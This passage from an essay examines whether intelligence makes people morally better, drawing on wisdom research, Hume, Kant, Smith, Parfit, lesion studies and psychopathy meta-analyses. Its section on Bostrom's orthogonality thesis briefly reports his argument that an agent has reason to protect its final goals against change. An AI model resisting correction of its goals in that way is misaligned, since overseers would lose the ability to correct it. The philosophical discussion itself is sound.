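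Brienza and Grossmann also surveyed 2,145 Americans online about conflicts in their own lives. People with more education and income reported less wise reasoning. People also reported less of it when they had higher status than the person they were arguing with, partly because they felt less close to that person. States with higher social class had lower average wise reasoning, with a correlation of -.39, but correlations between averages are often much larger than those between individuals.

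The researchers suggest that people with little money depend more on family and friends, and so have more need to see both sides of a quarrel. When the people in Michigan discussed conflicts between groups in an unfamiliar country, education made no significant difference, which fits that explanation. The explanation is still a guess, because the researchers observed people's social class rather than assigning it. If it is right, intelligence could give people some of the knowledge that wise reasoning needs but also lead them into comfortable lives where they get less practice at it.

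### Why clever people may reason unwisely

Grossmann and Brienza (2018), in *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership*, discuss a letter from a woman whose husband shows political clips to their dinner guests and refuses to stop. A wise reader might point out that she may not know why he does it, that it could pass after the election, and that their friends' wishes matter as well as hers. An intelligent but self-centred reader might help her list every evening he has ruined. A more intelligent reader would make the list more convincing, which would make the argument worse when she read it to him.

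Stanovich explains cases like this by distinguishing the ability to reason from the disposition to use it well. IQ tests measure the ability, because the examiner sets the problem and everyone knows they should try their hardest. In a marital argument, nobody asks either spouse to find the best case for the other side, so they have to think of doing it themselves and want to do it.

Stanovich and West found that own-side bias hardly depends on intelligence. In one experiment, they told American students about a German car that was far more likely than an ordinary family car to kill people in other vehicles, and asked whether the United States should ban it. They told other students that an American car had the same record, and asked whether Germany should ban it. Whatever their test scores, the students were more willing to ban the German car in the United States than to let Germany ban the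 American one. Perkins and colleagues had earlier found that when people gave reasons on public questions, those with higher IQs produced more reasons for their own side but hardly any more for the other side.

Some researchers go further and argue that skilled reasoners are more biased, because they are better at defending what they want to believe. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed about 1,100 Americans a small table of figures that was easy to misread, since the right answer depended on comparing proportions, not finding the biggest number. They told some people that the figures came from a skin cream trial, and those who were good with numbers usually did better. They told others that the figures showed whether crime had fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. In this second group, being good with numbers helped mainly when the right answer suited people's politics, so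 liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who were not.

This finding became well known, but it has not held up well. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. It is safer to say that intelligence gives little protection against this kind of bias than that it makes the bias worse.

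People also reason less wisely about their own problems than about other people's. In experiments that Grossmann and Kross published in 2014, some participants imagined that their partner had been unfaithful, and others that a friend's partner had. Those thinking about a friend were more willing to admit what they did not know, consider other points of view and look for a compromise. Grossmann and Kross called this Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who judged other people's disputes well but managed his own life badly. The difference disappeared when people looked at their own problem as an outsider would.

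Each person got one of the problems at random, so the two groups should have been equally intelligent on average, and the difference must have come from how they used their ability. This gives some support to the Socratic suggestion that the solicitor judges well only at a distance. But the participants only imagined the affair, and reasoning with too little humility about a betrayal is very different from stealing.

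If wise reasoning depends this much on the situation, a single test can't capture it well. Grossmann and Brienza report that one person's wise reasoning varies from day to day at least as much as people differ from each other on average. Glück and Weststrate propose that knowledge and reasoning skill lead to wise behaviour only when a person stays calm, open-minded and concerned for others under stress. This would explain the variation, since someone may have the same knowledge every day but be calm enough to use it only on some days.

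### Whether wisdom directs other abilities

Psychologists have often suggested that intelligence and creativity are morally neutral and that wisdom directs them towards good ends. Zhang, Wang and Tian (2026), in *Can wisdom guide intelligence and creativity toward prosocial ends?*, tested this in two studies with 933 people. They found some evidence that wisdom directs creativity this way, but no consistent evidence that it does so for intelligence.

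*New psychology research reveals that wisdom acts as a moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first study in which 132 people wrote about how they would handle difficult situations, such as a graduating student's conflict with their parents over travel plans. The researchers divided them into two groups by how wisely they thought. Participants also described a time when they had solved a problem creatively, and said how willing they would be to share a limited supply of oxygen with a stranger in a submarine. The more creative people were less willing to share, but only in the less wise group.

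The second study used questionnaires with 801 people to measure everyday considerateness, such as letting someone else choose first. More creative people were more considerate, but only if they were also high in wisdom. Wisdom therefore seemed to add a benefit here, whereas in the first study it seemed to prevent harm. Both patterns fit the theory, though the evidence would be more convincing if both studies had found the same one.

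The researchers measured social intelligence, so their result is weak evidence about general intelligence. In the first study, they asked people how they would deal with problems such as a family disagreement or a dispute over consumer rights, and in the second they asked people to rate their own social skills. Neither is much like an IQ test. A sample of 132 is too small to detect a modest effect of wisdom on how people use their intelligence. Nobody in either study had to give up anything real.

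Another problem is that the second study's wisdom questionnaire covered fairness and benevolence as well as sharp thinking. People who say they are benevolent will naturally also say they are considerate, regardless of their other traits.

### When goodness is part of the definition

This problem affects much of the research. In 2019, a group of leading researchers agreed on a common model of wisdom, which Dong and colleagues summarise as morally grounded reasoning and problem-solving in matters that can affect other people. The handbook chapter *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2019) included in wisdom a concern for the greater good that is strong enough to overrule selfish goals. If wisdom means this, wise people are morally better than others by definition, and no survey is needed to show it.

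Defenders of these definitions can argue that they describe wisdom correctly. Aristotle would agree, and so would many of the researchers in a survey cited by Glück and colleagues, where altruism was rated as highly characteristic of wise people. Ordinary people are more divided. But even a correct definition can't show whether good judgement makes people kinder. Testing that requires a measure of judgement that doesn't include kindness.

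The link between wisdom and goodness depends on which test of wisdom researchers use. *Wisdom and value orientations* compared six measures of wisdom with the values that people said they held. Benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone) correlated positively with wisdom on only two of the six: the Three-Dimensional scale, which includes compassion, and the Self-Transcendence Inventory, which includes feelings of unity with other people. Three of the other four measures had no reliable link with any of the values.

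Tests of wise reasoning partly avoid this problem because they measure how people think about a conflict rather than how much they care about others. Brienza and Grossmann note that scores on their questionnaire correlate only weakly to moderately with empathy. *Wisdom and Prosocial Behavior* (2023) used ten statements of this type and found that wiser people scored higher on every indicator of prosocial behaviour. This is better evidence, but the statements still covered willingness to compromise and self-transcendence, which are fairly close to the behaviour they were supposed to predict.

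A more direct approach is to examine each part of a questionnaire separately. When Glück and colleagues did this with the Three-Dimensional scale, inductive reasoning correlated at .31 with the part about thinking and at .29 with the part about reflection, but had no significant correlation with the part about compassion. The compassion statements were the least consistent with each other, which would weaken any correlation. Even so, any connection between this scale and intelligence seems to come from the parts about how people think rather than the part about whether they care.

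## Whether reasoning well commits a person to being good

The Austrians who were better at inductive reasoning were not noticeably more likely to call themselves compassionate. But completing a pattern is very different from thinking about how to live. Some philosophers believe that anyone who reasoned well enough about how to live would have to care about other people, so a wicked person has always made a mistake in reasoning. If they are right, the idea of a perfect reasoner who is bad is incoherent.

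The argument that intelligence leads to goodness has three premises:

1. Some moral claims are true, and people can discover them by reasoning.
2. More intelligent people are more likely to discover them.
3. Anyone who knows that an act is right has some motivation to do it.

It follows that more intelligent people are more likely to have some motivation to do what is right. But that motivation can be weak. The solicitor might feel slightly reluctant each time he steals from his client, and steal anyway. To conclude that intelligent people behave better, we would also have to show that the motivation is often strong enough to change what they do.

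### Whether there are moral truths

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Their best evidence is that a few such claims seem more certain than any argument against them. For example, torturing a child for fun would be wrong even if a whole society enjoyed it. We cannot see or touch moral facts, but the same is true of numbers. Realists also point out that a critic who tells us to believe only what the evidence supports has accepted one truth about what people ought to do.

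The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that there are no such truths. He thought that moral claims purport to describe facts that give everyone a reason to act, whatever they want, and that nothing else in the universe is like that. He also noted that moral views vary with ways of life. People probably approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, not the other way round. Realists can answer that many moral disagreements come from mistakes about other facts, or from self-interest. Slave owners, for instance, had a lot of money at stake.

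Relativists take a middle position, on which moral claims are true only relative to a particular society's code. This leaves something for intelligent people to discover, but it does not support the argument, because an intelligent child in a slave-owning society would just learn sooner than a less intelligent one that slavery is allowed.

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume accepted that people make moral judgements, but denied that they do so by reasoning alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains his argument that if wrongness were an abstract relation that reason could detect, it would exist wherever that relation held, even between things that cannot do wrong, such as trees. In Hume's example, an acorn grows into an oak that overshadows and kills its parent tree. A son who murders his father stands in the same relation to him,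 yet nobody blames the oak. Hume concluded that we find an act wicked only when we consult our own feelings of disapproval. A realist could reply that reason can also discover a further fact, that the son knew what he was doing.

Hume thought some people's feelings are a better guide than others'. He held that we correct for our own interests and loyalties by imagining how someone's character affects the people who deal with him. Intelligence could well help with that. So the argument may not need full moral realism, provided that people who reason well would end up approving of the same things.

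### Whether intelligence helps people find them

Many moral questions depend partly on questions of fact. To decide whether a city should cap rents, someone has to predict what will happen to people who are still looking for a flat. Intelligence should also help people notice that they excuse in themselves what they condemn in others. If moral claims are facts about the world, then a more intelligent agent should find them more easily, as Myers and Everett (2026) put it in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*

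One objection is that people reason worst when they have something to gain, as they often do in moral matters. Own-side bias hardly depended on intelligence among the students Stanovich and West studied, so greater intelligence may help least with moral questions in which people have a stake.

Another problem is that moral reasoning lacks independent data. An experiment can show a physicist that her elegant theory is false, but we test a moral principle mainly against our judgements about particular cases. We owe many of those judgements to our upbringing or, some critics add, to evolution. A brilliant person who began with cruel judgements could remove every inconsistency and still have a cruel moral code. Moral philosophers, who have presumably thought about these matters as carefully as anyone, still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat.

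A defender can say that moral data exist, because people who suffer can tell us about it. Autobiographies by former slaves such as Frederick Douglass gave readers in the northern United States facts they could not easily have worked out at home. But a reader had to think that a slave's suffering mattered before he could treat the book as evidence that slavery was wrong. The second premise is therefore plausible for people who start with roughly decent judgements, and much weaker for anyone else.

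### Whether knowing what is right motivates

Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. In *Kant's Analysis of Obligation*, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard contrasts it with externalism, the view that someone could understand that an act is right, and why, yet have no motive to do it.

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith defended internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994) by asking what happens when a good person changes her mind. Suppose a friend convinces a woman who has always voted for one party that she ought to vote for another. Her motivation will change along with her judgement, as an internalist expects. An externalist has to say that she had a general desire to do whatever is right, and has now learned that it means voting differently. Smith thought this account misdescribes good people,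 because they care directly about their children or about the poor and not about rightness in the abstract. But a person can care about both. Someone who lies awake unsure whether to report a colleague, and wants above all to do the right thing, seems admirable.

The main objection to internalism appeals to the amoralist, a person who knows what is right but does not care. Suppose the solicitor says, "Of course it's wrong to steal from her. It doesn't bother me in the slightest." His advice to clients shows that he can recognise wrongdoing, so we seem to understand what he means.

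Internalists have replied that the amoralist does not really judge his thefts to be wrong. According to R. M. Hare, such a person may use "wrong" in inverted commas, meaning only that other people call theft wrong. This is hard to believe of the solicitor, who can reach a sound verdict on a dispute that nobody else has yet considered. Smith compared the amoralist to someone blind from birth who names colours correctly with the help of a machine but, on one view, still lacks our colour concepts. However, the blind person lacks the experience of seeing colour, whereas the amoralist lacks only the motive, and the two sides disagree about whether he needs that motive to understand the word. Some philosophers look for real amoralists among psychopaths, but how well psychopaths understand moral words is also disputed.

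Smith defended a weaker form of internalism, on which a person who judges an act right either has some motivation to do it or is irrational in practice. This allows for someone with severe depression who knows she ought to ring her sister but feels no inclination to do it. The solicitor could also know that stealing is wrong and not care, so long as we count him as irrational.

Internalists who deny that the solicitor has moral knowledge can keep the third premise, but they undermine the second. If a person must already be inclined to avoid theft to know that it is wrong, then intelligence alone may not be enough to acquire that knowledge. The solicitor is highly intelligent, yet on this view he does not know that theft is wrong.

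### Hume's case that reason supplies no ends

Hume's objection is deeper, because he argued that no conclusion of reasoning could move anyone without help from a desire. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he begins with the two kinds of reasoning he recognised. Abstract reasoning, such as arithmetic, affects what we do only when we already have a purpose. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know how much will pay his debts. Through the other kind we learn what causes what, but this does not concern us if we are indifferent to both the cause and the effect. Learning that fertiliser helps tomatoes grow will not lead someone to buy it if they have no wish to grow tomatoes.

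If reason cannot push us towards an action, Hume continued, it cannot hold us back from one either, because only an opposing push could do that. Hume thought that when a father resists the urge to shout at his child, another passion, such as kindness to children, has overcome his anger. We may credit reason instead, because this passion is so calm that we mistake it for reason.

Hume added that a desire cannot be false because, unlike a belief, it does not represent anything. We may loosely call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or when we choose means that won't work. A man who wants a pear because he thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it when he learns that it isn't. Otherwise, a desire cannot conflict with reason. In Hume's most famous example, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

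Hume agreed that moral opinions affect what people do. He inferred that they cannot come from reason alone, since reason alone moves nobody to act. This challenges the three-premise argument as a whole, because on his view moral knowledge discovered by reasoning alone would not move us, and any that does move us must have come partly from something else.

Hume's argument that reason alone cannot produce moral opinion has gaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume wrote elsewhere that beliefs about future pleasure and pain cause desires, so it is hard to see how he could rule out in advance that a belief about cruelty might do the same. He also seems to assume that if moral opinion can produce an action and reason alone cannot, then reason alone cannot produce moral opinion. That principle is doubtful, because a match can start a fire that heats a house even though the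 match cannot heat the house itself.

Hume called reason "the slave of the passions," but Millican (2023), in *Hume*, warns against taking this to mean that reason is powerless. Reason constantly changes what people do by showing them where their desires lead. On Hume's view, intelligence does not make a person kind, but a kind person who becomes more intelligent may well do more good, since she can see more clearly who needs help and what will help them.

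Scholars disagree about whether Hume thought reason even requires us to take the means to our ends. Critics say that if reason requires only this, and people always act on their strongest desire, nobody could act irrationally. *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* answers that the force of a desire at a given moment can differ from its usual strength. A woman may want to stay healthy much more than she wants to smoke, until she smells someone else's cigarette. If she lights one, a follower of Hume can call her irrational without claiming that reason requires her to value her health.

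### Whether reason has something to say about ends

Followers of Kant think that reason does more than serve our desires. In *Skepticism about practical reason*, Korsgaard (1986) argues that Hume cannot rely on a point about motivation alone. People who are frightened, exhausted or grieving often fail to respond to reasons that they accept. A reason only has to be capable of moving a person insofar as she is rational, so her being unmoved does not show that she has no reason. Hume would first have to show that reason gives no guidance about which ends to pursue, which is the point in dispute. This defence answers the point about motivation, but Kantians must still say what guidance reason gives.

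Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tried to do that, roughly as follows:

1. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons.
2. What someone counts as a reason depends on how she sees herself, for instance as a mother, a teacher or a friend.
3. She needs some such identity only because she is a human being, who cannot act without reasons.
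4. Anyone who acts for reasons therefore has to value her own humanity.
5. To be consistent, she has to value the humanity of other people as well.

If this argument works, anyone who refuses to treat humanity as valuable has no reason to do anything at all, according to Kerstein's (2001) description of her position.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied to Korsgaard with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. The Mafioso reflects on his desires, and his identity gives him reasons, including some to hurt people. Korsgaard accepted that the code binds him in a way, but thought that he would give it up if he reflected for long enough. Her answer depends on the step from valuing oneself to valuing others, which is the weakest in her argument. A tennis player can accept that her opponent has a reason to win without having any reason to help him. Korsgaard answered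 that reasons, like the meanings of words, are public. If you are hurting someone and she shouts at you to stop, you hear a reason and not just a noise. That may be right, but the Mafioso could understand the reason and still carry on hurting her.

Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks the more basic question of why someone who steps back from his desires must decide by reasons at all, given that reasons apply to every similar case. If he could decide each case separately, he could treat his own pain and a stranger's differently without contradicting himself.

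The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that altruism involves recognising that other people are as real as oneself. He compared this to recognising that the future is as real as the present. Someone who will need Italian next year has a reason to start learning it now, even if he has no present desire to. Similarly, if a stranger is standing on my foot, I not only want him to move but think he has a reason to, and I would have to accept the same reason if I were standing on his. An egoist can reply that the cases differ because the person who will need Italian is the same person who is learning it, while the man with the sore foot is someone else. Nagel later accepted that some reasons depend on whose interests are at stake.

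Alan Gewirth claimed that a selfish person contradicts himself. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts needs freedom and a basic level of well-being, and must therefore claim a right to them. A person's only ground for claiming this right is that he acts for purposes. Other people do too, so he has to grant them the same right. If the argument were sound, it would tie goodness to something close to intelligence, since intelligent people should be better at spotting contradictions. But a thief can need his freedom, and fight to keep it, without claiming that anyone has a duty to respect it.

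### What fully rational people would want

Smith tried to keep all three premises without denying that action requires desire. He proposed that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and desires that fit together as well as possible. On his account, an act is right if everyone would want it done in her situation if they were fully rational.

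On this theory, someone who judges an act right believes that she would want to do it if she were thinking perfectly. If she does not want to do it at all, her desires conflict with her own view of what a better-informed and more coherent version of herself would want. Rationality therefore requires her to change what she wants, much as it requires someone to give up a belief that she thinks the evidence refutes.

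The theory depends on whether fully rational people would want the same things. Smith's main evidence was that moral argument has already brought people closer to agreement, for instance about slavery. Critics doubt that the agreement would extend to everyone. Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer. This Caligula has his facts right and has no conflicting desires, so it is hard to identify a mistake that more thinking would correct. Smith accepted that without such agreement among fully rational people, there would be no moral truths of the kind he described.

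Even if a fully rational Caligula is possible, most people might still converge on similar moral views if they were rational and informed enough, because they begin with some sympathy for one another. That would support a link between intelligence and goodness among people, though not among all conceivable minds. The link could be slight, because no one has all the relevant information, and two people with IQs of 100 and 130 may both be so far from full rationality that the difference between them hardly matters.

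### Pain on future Tuesdays

The British philosopher Derek Parfit had a more direct objection to Hume. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. He knows that the pain will be just as bad and that he will be the one to feel it. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

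This preference passes Hume's test, since it does not rest on a false belief and the man makes no mistake about means. Yet it seems irrational, because the day of the week does not affect how much an operation hurts. If it is irrational, Hume was wrong to hold that reason cannot criticise ends.

Parfit thought that the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, whether or not they do. Realists can then ask why it should matter whose agony it is, if it doesn't matter what day it falls on. This step is much harder to defend, because the difference between me and a stranger is not arbitrary in the way that the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday is, and Parfit himself allowed people to give extra weight to their own well-being.

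A follower of Hume might say that the man in Parfit's case has conflicting preferences, since on Tuesday he will bitterly regret his choice. That would explain why he seems irrational without implying that we can use reason to judge ends. Sharon Street argued in 2009 that a person like this, once we imagine him in detail, looks very strange but not mistaken. Parfit's case still counts somewhat against Hume's view, because most people find it hard to believe that choosing agony is no worse than having an unusual taste. It is much weaker evidence that selfish people are irrational.

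### The orthogonality thesis

Kantians and realists try to show that a fully rational person would be good. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is instead about intelligence in the instrumental sense. He claims that more or less any level of it could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, an artificial mind could devote superhuman intelligence to counting the grains of sand on a beach.

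The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom says that Parfit's man is not a counterexample to the thesis. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly, which is all that intelligence requires in this sense. The thesis could also hold even if anyone who fully understood the moral facts would have to act on them, because an agent might be superb at planning but lack the further ability needed to understand those facts. In terms of the three-premise argument, Bostrom can accept that there are moral truths but deny that any amount of intelligence guarantees discovering them. He can also accept that an agent discovers them and feels some motivation to act on them, because a stronger desire might override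 it.

He compares the thesis with Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate. Hume's view would support the thesis, but the thesis does not depend on it. A mind might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires, and still reliably steer events towards some goal.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected to this use of "intelligence" in 2022. They argued that people can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, so a machine that surpassed people in general intelligence should be able to do the same. Others have used Gewirth's argument about consistency to suggest that AI systems would converge on certain moral principles under only mild constraints.

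Bostrom's defenders can grant that an intelligent machine could ask the question. But it would need some standard for answering it, and it might have only the goals it already has. Bostrom also argues that an agent usually has a reason to protect its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Someone who wanted only to be rich would not willingly take a pill that made him generous. But an agent might change its goals because it wants to become more compassionate, or so that others will trust it. Bostrom adds that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what they value. A person might therefore come to care about others by thinking about what he wants, even if a machine with a precisely defined goal would not.

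The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so it is compatible with a correlation between intelligence and goodness. Myers and Everett make this point about machines. They cite evidence that more capable AI systems tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, and attribute this largely to deliberate safety training rather than intelligence itself.

### Whether people believe in the link

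Many people seem to assume that intelligence and goodness go together. Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies (they recorded their plans in advance) with about 3,900 mostly British participants. In some of them, participants read that experts had rated a man or a machine either extremely high or very low in intelligence. They expected the intelligent ones to be more moral.

Participants might have meant only that an intelligent agent would understand moral rules better. So in later studies the researchers asked separately about moral competence, such as predicting which actions would turn out badly, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those goals are. In one study, a character named Tom began with very low intelligence and then took a pill that made him superhumanly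 intelligent. On a seven-point scale, participants' ratings of his moral competence rose by about 2.4 points, and their ratings of his moral motivation rose by about 0.8. When a technical breakthrough gave an AI called OmegaAI the same increase in intelligence, its moral motivation rating rose roughly twice as much as Tom's.

These results are evidence about what people believe, and the belief could be false. People may also hold it only weakly. The same participants trusted Tom no more after he took the pill than before, and they thought he had become more dangerous. An earlier study by Koverola and colleagues found that people associated superhuman mental enhancement with immorality.

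The belief could, however, distort research on whether the link is real. Participants in one of the studies also inferred intelligence from morality, and thought that a man with very low morality was particularly unintelligent. If teachers or colleagues also assume that intelligence and morality go together, they may rate clever people as kinder than they are. A researcher who compared those ratings with IQ scores would then find a correlation even if intelligence and kindness were unrelated.

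## People with normal or high intelligence and impaired morality

Researchers can avoid biased ratings by examining individuals' intelligence and moral behaviour separately and in detail. Neurologists have described people who did well on IQ tests but became irresponsible after a brain injury, or never became responsible. Psychologists have also compared intelligence with psychopathic traits in tens of thousands of people.

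### What a dissociation proves

A clever person who behaves badly shows that intelligence does not guarantee goodness, but not that the brain has separate systems for the two. Behaving well might be harder than completing the patterns in an IQ test. If moral behaviour drew more heavily than IQ tests on the same mental resources, mild damage to those resources would affect moral behaviour first. Similarly, a phone with a weak signal can send a text message but can't stream a film, even though both use the same network.

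Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which each of two patients has lost a capacity that the other has kept. This makes it much less likely that difficulty explains the losses, because two capacities can't each be harder than the other. Here, the second patient would have very low intelligence and normal moral concern.

Even in a clear case, "intact" intelligence only means that the patient passed the tests the examiners gave. A patient can have a high IQ score and still have lost some other part of intelligence, such as the ability to stick to a plan.

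### The patient EVR

The best-known case is a man researchers call EVR. According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, he was happily married with two children, and a leader in his community, before he developed a tumour at the front of his brain. Surgeons removed it when he was 35, and the operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, roughly the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that EVR then lost work because he was disorganised and unreliable, and went bankrupt in an ill-advised business. His marriage ended, as did a hasty relationship with a disreputable partner, and he eventually had to move in with his parents.

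Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, who published the case in 1985, found that EVR's IQ was well above average. Yet he could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing menus and seating plans and driving to each place to see how busy it was.

In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had forgotten how people ought to behave. They asked him to suggest ways of handling awkward social situations and to predict their consequences. They also asked him about moral dilemmas, including one about a man who can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. EVR did at least as well as healthy people. Damasio later recalled that EVR once listed plenty of good ways to deal with a problem, then added that he still wouldn't know what to do.

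Of Rest's four components, moral judgement seemed intact in EVR, at least when someone else described the problem to him. Implementation had clearly failed, and moral motivation probably had too. The tests did not measure whether he noticed moral problems in his own life, because the examiner always pointed them out to him.

Damasio's explanation was that EVR had lost the feelings that normally steer people away from bad choices. He and his colleagues tested this idea with a card game in which players choose from four decks, two of which pay well at first but lose money in the long run. The totals are too hard to track, but healthy players gradually come to avoid the bad decks, and they begin to sweat slightly before reaching for one. Patients with damage like EVR's keep choosing the bad decks and don't sweat beforehand. The theory fits these results well, but as Schneider and Koenigs point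 out, it doesn't explain why these patients also become more irritable and quicker to anger.

EVR kept his general intelligence but lost part of what makes a person reliable and considerate. He also became bad at reaching his own ends, and Greene and Haidt (2002) note that patients like him are more likely to hurt themselves than other people. So if "intelligence" means instrumental rationality, his case does not show that a person can keep it while losing these moral qualities.

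Studies of groups of patients give somewhat better evidence of a moral change. Schneider and Koenigs report that people with this kind of damage shared less money with anonymous partners than other people did, and were less likely to repay a partner who had trusted them with money. Their moral judgement was also less normal than EVR's answers suggested. In dilemmas where one can save several people by directly harming one, the patients were more willing to approve of the harm. That is not necessarily a mistake, because some philosophers give the same answer after long thought. But the patients were also more lenient about failed attempts to hurt someone. Most people would think very badly of a man who put what he believed was poison in a friend's coffee, even if it was actually sugar.

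Some adults do become dangerous after such injuries. *Impaired social response reversal* (2000) describes J.S., who became aggressive and callous after an injury to the right side of his frontal lobes. Unlike the five psychopathic prisoners in the study, he had trouble recognising anger and disgust in other people's faces. Brain damage and psychopathy can therefore produce similar behaviour in different ways.

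All of this evidence comes from small groups, often of five to ten patients, and no two injuries are the same. Tumours grow slowly, so the brain may have partly adapted before surgery, and blows to the head usually damage other areas too.

### Damage in infancy

EVR had 35 years to learn how to behave before his operation. In 1999, a team at the University of Iowa described two young adults, a woman and a man, who had suffered frontal brain damage before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over the woman when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the man when he was three months old. Both seemed to recover well.

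When the woman was three, her parents noticed that punishment had little effect on her. As a teenager she stole from her family and from shops, lied constantly and attacked people. She had a baby at 18 and was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The man ran up large debts, committed clumsy thefts, sometimes assaulted people and did nothing for a child he had fathered. Neither showed any guilt. Both had grown up in stable homes with educated parents, and their brothers and sisters behaved normally, so upbringing is unlikely to explain their behaviour.

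Both scored between the 25th and 75th percentiles on every part of the IQ test that the team reported, which is well within the ordinary range. But when the team asked them about moral dilemmas, they reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, as children of about ten do. They could also think of few ways to settle a quarrel. EVR could explain what a decent person would do, but these two had apparently never learned it. Their moral judgement had failed, as well as their motivation and implementation.

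The Iowa team suggested that the injury had prevented the two from learning from reward and punishment. This is a problem for Aristotle's account of upbringing, in which children gradually come to enjoy just acts by practising them. These two had normal intelligence and parents who guided them well, but that was not enough to make them moral. Their behaviour may also have made the problem worse, because a child who drives away her friends gets less practice at friendship.

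Two people are a very small sample, and researchers were more likely to hear of children who turned out badly than of children with similar injuries who grew up without trouble. Schneider and Koenigs describe another case, J.P., whose frontal lobes had been abnormal since birth. He had average intellectual abilities, but he lied incessantly, stole cars and had to leave school. Schneider and Koenigs also report a later comparison in which people with early damage approved of blatantly selfish acts of violence that people injured as adults rejected. The early-damage group did not seem indifferent to others, though. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency*, they usually approved of acts that helped other people when the dilemma was easy. They seemed to go wrong when they had to weigh someone else's welfare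 against their own interests.

### Psychopathy and intelligence

Very few people have injuries like these, but many people have some psychopathic traits. Psychopathy is a cluster of lasting personality traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, deceitfulness and impulsiveness. The best-known measure is the Psychopathy Checklist, which has four facets:

- interpersonal: superficial charm, lying and manipulation
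- affective: little empathy or guilt
- lifestyle: impulsiveness and irresponsibility
- antisocial: early behaviour problems and crime

Researchers often call anyone who scores 30 or more out of 40 on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised a psychopath, but people have psychopathic traits to different degrees, with no natural dividing line. Antisocial personality disorder is a separate diagnosis, based more on behavior, such as repeatedly breaking the law. Only a minority of those who meet its criteria count as psychopaths. Conduct disorder is a similar diagnosis for children and teenagers.

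In 1941 the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley listed "good intelligence" among the marks of the psychopath, and films have since portrayed many brilliant murderers. But criminals on average score lower on IQ tests, so one could equally expect psychopaths to be less intelligent than average. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 94 studies with 46,784 participants. Michels's *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* is a separate meta-analysis. The "dark triad" consists of psychopathy, narcissism (a sense of superiority and a wish to dominate) and Machiavellianism (cold manipulation with no firm moral standards). The last column of the table gives approximate values, calculated from the correlations in these papers using Dunlap's formula.

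| Trait | Meta-analysis | Correlation with intelligence | Chance that the more intelligent of two people has more of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, overall | Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues | -.07 | 48% |
| Interpersonal facet | Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues | .14 | 54% |
| Affective facet | Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues | -.16 | 45% |
| Antisocial personality disorder | Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues | -.13 | 46% |
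| Conduct disorder | Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues | -.11 | 46% |
| Psychopathy, overall | *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* | -.08 | 48% |
| Machiavellianism | *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* | .02 | 51% |
| Narcissism | *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* | .02 | 51% |

The evil genius is clearly not typical. Psychopaths are, if anything, slightly less intelligent than other people, and any link between intelligence and Machiavellianism or narcissism is too small to distinguish from zero. According to Michels, there is also no convincing evidence that psychopaths are especially good at manipulating others, a skill that some people find hard to explain without higher intelligence.

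Psychopathic people are not typically unintelligent, and a high IQ is almost no protection against being callous and deceitful. If the correlation between IQ and psychopathy is -.07 and both traits are normally distributed, about 44 per cent of people with an IQ of 130 would be more psychopathic than average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no link.

The facet results suggest that intelligence goes with more charm and manipulation but also with more empathy and guilt, so the two links partly cancel out. The link with charm and manipulation is doubtful, because it only just reached statistical significance and the interpersonal facet had no link with verbal intelligence, which a smooth talker would presumably need most. Michels found no link between this facet and intelligence. He agrees with Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues that the impulsive and antisocial side of psychopathy goes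 with slightly lower intelligence.

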